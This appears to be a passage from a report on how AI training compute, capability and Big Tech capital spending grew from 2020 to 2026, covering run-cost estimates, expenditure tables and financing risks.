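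GPT-4.5 was a disappointment. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than an earlier, smaller Claude model and saw this as "a big disaster". But *Pre-training isn't dead* fits a trend to eight Llama 3 models of different sizes, all released within eight months, and finds that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by at least as much as the trend predicted from its extra compute. Other companies had found cheaper ways to make larger improvements.

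In December 2026 Anthropic's Kaplan said that most of that year's Claude models, including some of the best, were each trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. That limit is less than a quarter of Grok 3's compute. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who had worked with Kaplan on the 2020 scaling laws, added that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude takes, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

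Outside estimates support him. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed guesses about such runs, had estimated that the Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In a reply to backslashN, he now thinks several of them took less than 10²⁶, which would make his earlier guess for those models at least three times too high. Epoch AI estimated 1.5 × 10²⁶ for the first Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, but labelled the figure speculative. Kaplan's statement covers only 2026 and does not directly contradict that figure, but an older model is now less likely to have been that large, so the table omits it.

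The rows for PaLM, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3 do not depend on test scores, so the dates of the 10-fold and 1,000-fold runs still hold. The record after mid-2025 is much less reliable, because developers keep their figures secret and estimates from test scores have proved too high for at least one of the leading companies. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten models above 10²⁶ operations by 2026, but nobody can now check that number for the same reasons. If compute had grown fivefold a year since Grok 3, the largest run in December 2026 would be around 8 × 10²⁷ operations, more than 25,000 times GPT-3's. No one has reported a run that large, so either someone has hidden one or growth in the largest runs has slowed.

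Kaplan said "most", and Nesov points out that the statement is compatible with a larger figure for Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable. He guesses 3 × 10²⁶ for the first version of Fable 5, which would be close to 1,000 times GPT-3's compute. He expects Anthropic's next large model to take about 1.5 × 10²⁷, or nearly 5,000 times GPT-3's compute. Anthropic has postponed that run by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

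Kaplan believes that a developer could now stay at the frontier indefinitely without any training run above 10²⁶, even if it did nothing to restrain its own research. He thinks algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capability in recent years. In 2024 Epoch AI attributed about two thirds of the previous decade's improvement in language models to scale. Both claims can be true because they cover different periods. Nearly everyone in the 2020 debate assumed that a better model meant a larger run, but by 2026 forecasters could no longer assume this.

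This progress still depends on compute. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training text and reinforcement learning. Of these three uses, only reinforcement learning is fully counted in a model's own compute total. A developer can also train a small model on the output of a large one, and the small model's total then excludes the compute used to train the large one.

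### Whether capability jumped

GPT-4's MMLU score was nearly twice GPT-3's, but Gopher and Chinchilla had already covered more than half the distance, so the jump looks sudden only when OpenAI's models are considered alone. MMLU is also a poor measure of later progress. GPT-4o scored 88.7 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2. According to Understanding AI, about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, which puts the practical ceiling at around 93 and leaves newer models only a few points to gain.

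Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many tests of different difficulty into one score with no ceiling. On this index, the best models without reasoning, which answer straight away, improved by about 6 points a year. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, and Epoch AI finds that the rise has been linear.

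The pace did change, but not when a larger run arrived. The first 100-fold models appeared well before the change and the first 1,000-fold model five months after it. Grok 3 set the record for compute, but the trend line did not visibly shift. Anthropic's figures show the same thing within one company. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same pretraining loss, 0.279 on Anthropic's scale, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the company's own version of the index.

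Particular abilities may still change suddenly while the index rises steadily, because averaging over many tests smooths out the jumps. Progress may also have sped up in the second half of 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On Anthropic's version of the index, where Fable 5.2 scores 179.4, the scores of three unreleased models rose from 175.8 in August to 186.3 in November. That rise of 10.5 points in three months is about three times Epoch AI's rate, but three models from one company are weak evidence.

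Pretraining has sped up as well. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 in mid-2024 and stayed there until early 2025. By April 2026 it had fallen to 0.250, and the November model reached 0.225. The evaluation group METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025. Capability scores have not sped up nearly as much, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about why.

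## Company accounts: how far spending rose from 2020 to 2026

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta raised their capital expenditure only moderately in the two years after GPT-3, then almost fivefold between 2023 and 2026. Only a small part of that money pays for the kind of training run that Jones and Gwern had in mind, but a single run now takes a much larger share of a big company's budget than it did in 2020.

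The table gives capital expenditure in billions of dollars. Figures up to 2025 are for calendar years, come from the companies' published results, and include finance leases at Microsoft and Meta. Amazon's figures are gross, so its 2020 figure is somewhat higher than the net $35 billion its accounts imply. The 2026 row shows the companies' plans as reported in October in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), using the top of the range where a company gave one.

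| Year | Alphabet | Amazon | Microsoft | Meta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 22 | 40 | 21 | 16 | 99 |
| 2021 | 25 | 61 | 28 | 19 | 133 |
| 2022 | 31 | 64 | 28 | 32 | 155 |
| 2023 | 32 | 53 | 41 | 28 | 154 |
| 2024 | 53 | 83 | 76 | 39 | 251 |
| 2025 | 91 | 131 | 118 | 72 | 412 |
| 2026 (planned) | 205 | 220 | 170 | 145 | 740 |

### Did GPT-3 or ChatGPT start the rise?

The total grew by $56 billion between 2020 and 2022, but GPT-3 probably had little to do with it. Amazon, which was building warehouses for the surge in online shopping during the pandemic, accounted for $24 billion of the increase. Alphabet's capital expenditure rose by only $9 billion over the two years and fell from 12 to 11 per cent of its revenue. If GPT-3 had convinced Alphabet's executives that they were drastically underspending, that share should have gone up. It rose later, reaching 23 per cent in 2025.

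The upturn in spending appears in the annual totals in 2024, but quarterly results show that it began earlier. Microsoft spent $6.8 billion in the last three months of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and $11.5 billion in the same months of 2023. Alphabet's spending rose from $7.6 billion to $11.0 billion over the same period. These increases are not visible in the four-company total because Amazon was cutting back on warehouses in 2023, and Meta spent less while it redesigned its data centres for AI.

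Chip sales rose even earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, while the four companies' total spending stayed flat. Nvidia had other customers, but the most likely explanation is that the large companies first moved money from other equipment to AI chips and increased their budgets later.

Epoch AI credits ChatGPT with starting the boom. The timing fits, but it can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of Microsoft's $10 billion commitment to OpenAI or the release of GPT-4, both of which followed within four months. Some of the spending began earlier. In May 2022, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* mentioned big investments in AI chips by Facebook, Google and DeepMind that were about to come into use, and predicted that $10 million training runs would become increasingly ordinary. In October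 2022, a month before ChatGPT, Meta told investors that AI would drive nearly all the growth in its capital expenditure the following year. But Meta wanted the chips mostly for choosing which posts and advertisements to show people, and it ended up spending less in 2023 than in 2022.

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that there was a large overhang before ChatGPT, which it describes in terms of industrial capacity. Factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and could switch to AI chips. Most office work was already done on computers. This helps explain why spending could rise so quickly once companies wanted to spend. The account is weaker support for Jones's argument, because the factories needed time to switch and customers' enthusiasm for a product persuaded the companies to order.

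### What the money pays for

Most of the $740 billion will not pay for training. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Gemini for corporate customers. DeepMind shares the other half with internal systems such as those that recommend videos. According to outside estimates from mid-2025, Meta used about half of its AI chips for recommendations and advertising, although the company has since shifted towards frontier AI. Amazon's total still includes warehouses and delivery equipment.

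OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their machines from the large cloud companies, so adding their compute budgets to the table would count many chips twice. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

The best breakdown for a single laboratory covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI combined press reports of OpenAI's finances with its own estimates of what the company's released models cost to train. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute that year. It spent $1.8 billion of that, or 26 per cent, on serving users and the other $5 billion on research. About a tenth of the research spending paid for the final training runs of released models. Those runs therefore accounted for about 7 per cent of OpenAI's total compute spending,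 while experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models accounted for about two thirds.

These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. One item was $1 billion of research compute spread over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two. The total also excludes what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Denain and Wu point out that experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

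OpenAI's compute spending has since grown to a reported $16 billion in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, has testified that it would reach $50 billion in 2026. Nobody has published a comparable breakdown for either year. If final runs still took 7 per cent, OpenAI would be spending $3.5 billion on them in 2026, across all its models. That share may well have changed, because reinforcement learning and the cost of serving users have both grown.

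### The cost of a single run

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training frontier models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They defined a frontier model as one of the ten largest by training compute at release. By their depreciation method, the final training run cost $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Gemini Ultra. All the hardware use in GPT-4's development, including experiments, cost $90 million, compared with $4 million for GPT-3.

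Estimates of training costs are higher when based on rental prices. Using these prices, Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* estimated that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Gemini Ultra $191 million. The gap is much wider for Gemini because Google trained it on its own TPUs, which cost Google far less than customers pay to rent them.

Gemini Ultra used about 160 times GPT-3's compute, which made it the sort of model Jones expected companies to start building in 2020. At Lambda's price, a run that size would have cost over $700 million then. By 2023, better chips and software that used them more fully had cut the rental price to roughly a quarter of that, so waiting saved Google a lot of money, even if the delay was not deliberate.

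Epoch AI has published the assumptions behind its GPT-4.5 estimate as 80 per cent ranges, from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Price of a chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

Multiplying the geometric midpoints gives 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. If the three uncertainties are independent, there is an 80 per cent chance that the cost was between roughly $200 million and $750 million, and about a 3 per cent chance that it exceeded $1 billion.

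This calculation also suggests that GPT-4.5 used more training compute than its test scores implied. At 35 per cent utilisation, 185 million H100-hours would provide about 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations, or 730 times GPT-3's compute, whereas Epoch AI's estimate from test scores was only 200 times. The higher multiple is more plausible because Epoch AI considers its evidence about the machine better than its evidence about the number of operations. It is also close to the 670-fold figure in *Pre-training isn't dead*.

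### Has any run cost $1 billion?

No company has disclosed a final training run that cost $1 billion, the sum Jones thought a technology giant could afford in 2020. In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry would spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year and up to $10 billion within two years. GPT-4.5, probably the largest model OpenAI trained in 2024, appears to have cost less than $500 million.

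Grok 4, the largest known training run, is the most likely to have cost more than $1 billion. Its 5 × 10²⁶ operations would cost about $800 million on H100s at 35 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour. But xAI indicated that about half of the compute went into reinforcement learning, which uses chips much less efficiently because the model spends most of its time generating answers. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 per cent utilisation for this stage. At 10 per cent for half the operations, the cost rises to $1.8 billion. However, xAI owned its machines, and Cottier and colleagues found that renting costs on average twice as much as using one's own hardware. Depending on the assumptions, Grok 4 cost between $400 million and $1.8 billion.

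Most of Anthropic's models were much cheaper. Its 2026 models mostly stayed under 10²⁶ operations, and a run of that size costs about $160 million at the same rental price and 35 per cent utilisation. Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model will take 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. That run would cost about $2.4 billion, and still more than $1 billion if newer chips had halved the price.

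Other kinds of cost passed $1 billion earlier. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. At about $25,000 for each H100, plus their allowances for servers and networking, the machine that trained GPT-4.5 would have cost between $2 billion and $5 billion. Second Thoughts calls developing a leading model "a multi-billion-dollar proposition". That description refers to development rather than any single training run, and it is consistent with OpenAI's $5 billion research bill.

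### Cotra's forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, also estimated how much companies would pay for one training run. She needed the estimate for her draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, which aimed to predict when AI would transform the economy. She assumed that the largest run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and that the cost would then double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of American national income.

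Cotra, like Jones, expected billion-dollar training runs, but she expected companies to take five years to get there. This part of her forecast was good. Going from GPT-3's $4.6 million to $1 billion in five years requires costs to grow about 2.9-fold a year. They grew about 2.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4.5, and Grok 4 may have reached $1 billion on time. Her assumption that growth would slow after 2025 is harder to judge, because the leading developers no longer publish what their runs cost.

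Her ceiling applied to a single training run, but the industry as a whole has already exceeded it. Epoch AI expects AI capital expenditure to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or about 3 per cent of American national income. Jones imagined someone spending that sum on one model after two 1,000-fold jumps. Companies have instead spread it over millions of chips that mostly do other work.

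### One run as a share of a giant's budget

The next table repeats Jones's budget comparison for 2020 and 2026. It compares the cost of the largest known training run at each date with Alphabet's capital expenditure, using rental prices for both runs. It omits research budgets because Alphabet's for 2026 is not yet known.

| | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known run | GPT-3, $4.6m | Grok 4, about $800m |
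| Alphabet's capital expenditure | $22bn | up to $205bn |
| Cost of the run as a share | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| A run 100 times larger | 2% | 39% |
| A run 1,000 times larger | 21% | 390% |

The cost of the largest run has grown about 170-fold and Alphabet's capital expenditure about ninefold, so the run's share of that expenditure has risen almost 20-fold. Repeating Grok 4 would still be a small expense for Alphabet, but another 100-fold increase would take a fifth of the largest capital budget in the company's history, even if newer chips halved the price. That is about the same share as a 1,000-fold increase would have taken in 2020.

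Google also had enough AI chips for a tenfold increase, but not a 100-fold one. Epoch AI estimates that it had the equivalent of about 4 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025. If it had stopped all its other AI work and run every chip on a single model for four months, at 35 per cent utilisation, it could have used about 29 times Grok 4's compute. Even a tenfold increase would have greatly harmed the rest of the business.

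AI laboratories now spend sums that only technology giants could afford in 2020. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, slightly less than one 100-fold run would have cost at Lambda's price. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, about ten times the cost of a $1 billion run.

### Signs that money has become a limit

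In 2020 Alphabet could have paid for a 100-fold run out of spare cash. By 2026 building programmes had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more on equipment than their operations brought in after other costs, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The $3 trillion covers future spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, including leases of up to 30 years.

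Companies have turned to borrowing to cover the difference. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). In its November report on financial stability, the Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this could make trouble in one part spread more easily. Chipmakers and cloud companies, for example, invest in AI laboratories, which use much of the money to buy or rent chips from them.

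Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing shows how far ahead the laboratories have committed to spending. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, counts about $800 billion promised to compute suppliers, including some $161 billion for five-year leases of Google's TPUs through the chip company Broadcom. Anthropic's customers have made no such commitments to it, and Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that these fixed commitments could squeeze its profits if demand slows.

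Investors had begun to worry too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) cites a Reuters report that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, three companies that rent out AI computing, fell more than 30 per cent in October. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent, to about 12 per cent below its October record. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over the two months. When share prices fall, companies raise less money from each share they sell, and nervous lenders charge higher interest.

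Alphabet could still pay for a $1 billion run, but it no longer has a large amount of spare cash each year that it could redirect if it changed its mind, because it has already committed the money to data centres. Chip factories, memory supply and electricity also limit how fast companies can build, whatever they are willing to pay.

### The case that revenue justifies the spending

People who defend the spending point to revenue, which OpenAI barely had in 2020. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Their combined revenue had already tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Very few technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue have even doubled it in a year.

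Anthropic's accounts suggest that large spending on compute can pay for itself. According to Parekh, the company spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in early 2025, but only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. That quarter it made an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the six quarters the filing covers. Its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, uses Anthropic as a case study and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop compute from growing.

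Chip rents also support this side. Companies had expected an AI chip to be worth using for three to five years. Second Thoughts reports that rents for four-year-old H100s, which had been falling, began to soar in 2026 because customers wanted every chip they could get. If old chips earn money for longer than their owners planned, the data centres are a better investment than they seemed. Investors also bought about $81 billion of Anthropic's shares in its November listing, two weeks after the worst day of the sell-off.

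The autumn figures are less encouraging. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 per cent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, after more than doubling in the second. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute, or almost 60 cents for each dollar of revenue, so the ratio of compute spending to revenue had started to rise again. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). By the end of November its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier.

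Even in the optimistic case, spending may not be able to keep growing at its recent pace. The leading laboratories have roughly quadrupled their compute each year, partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI calculates that once they can no longer increase their share, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, to sustain that growth in compute. It considers this feasible only if AI starts to make the whole economy grow dramatically faster.
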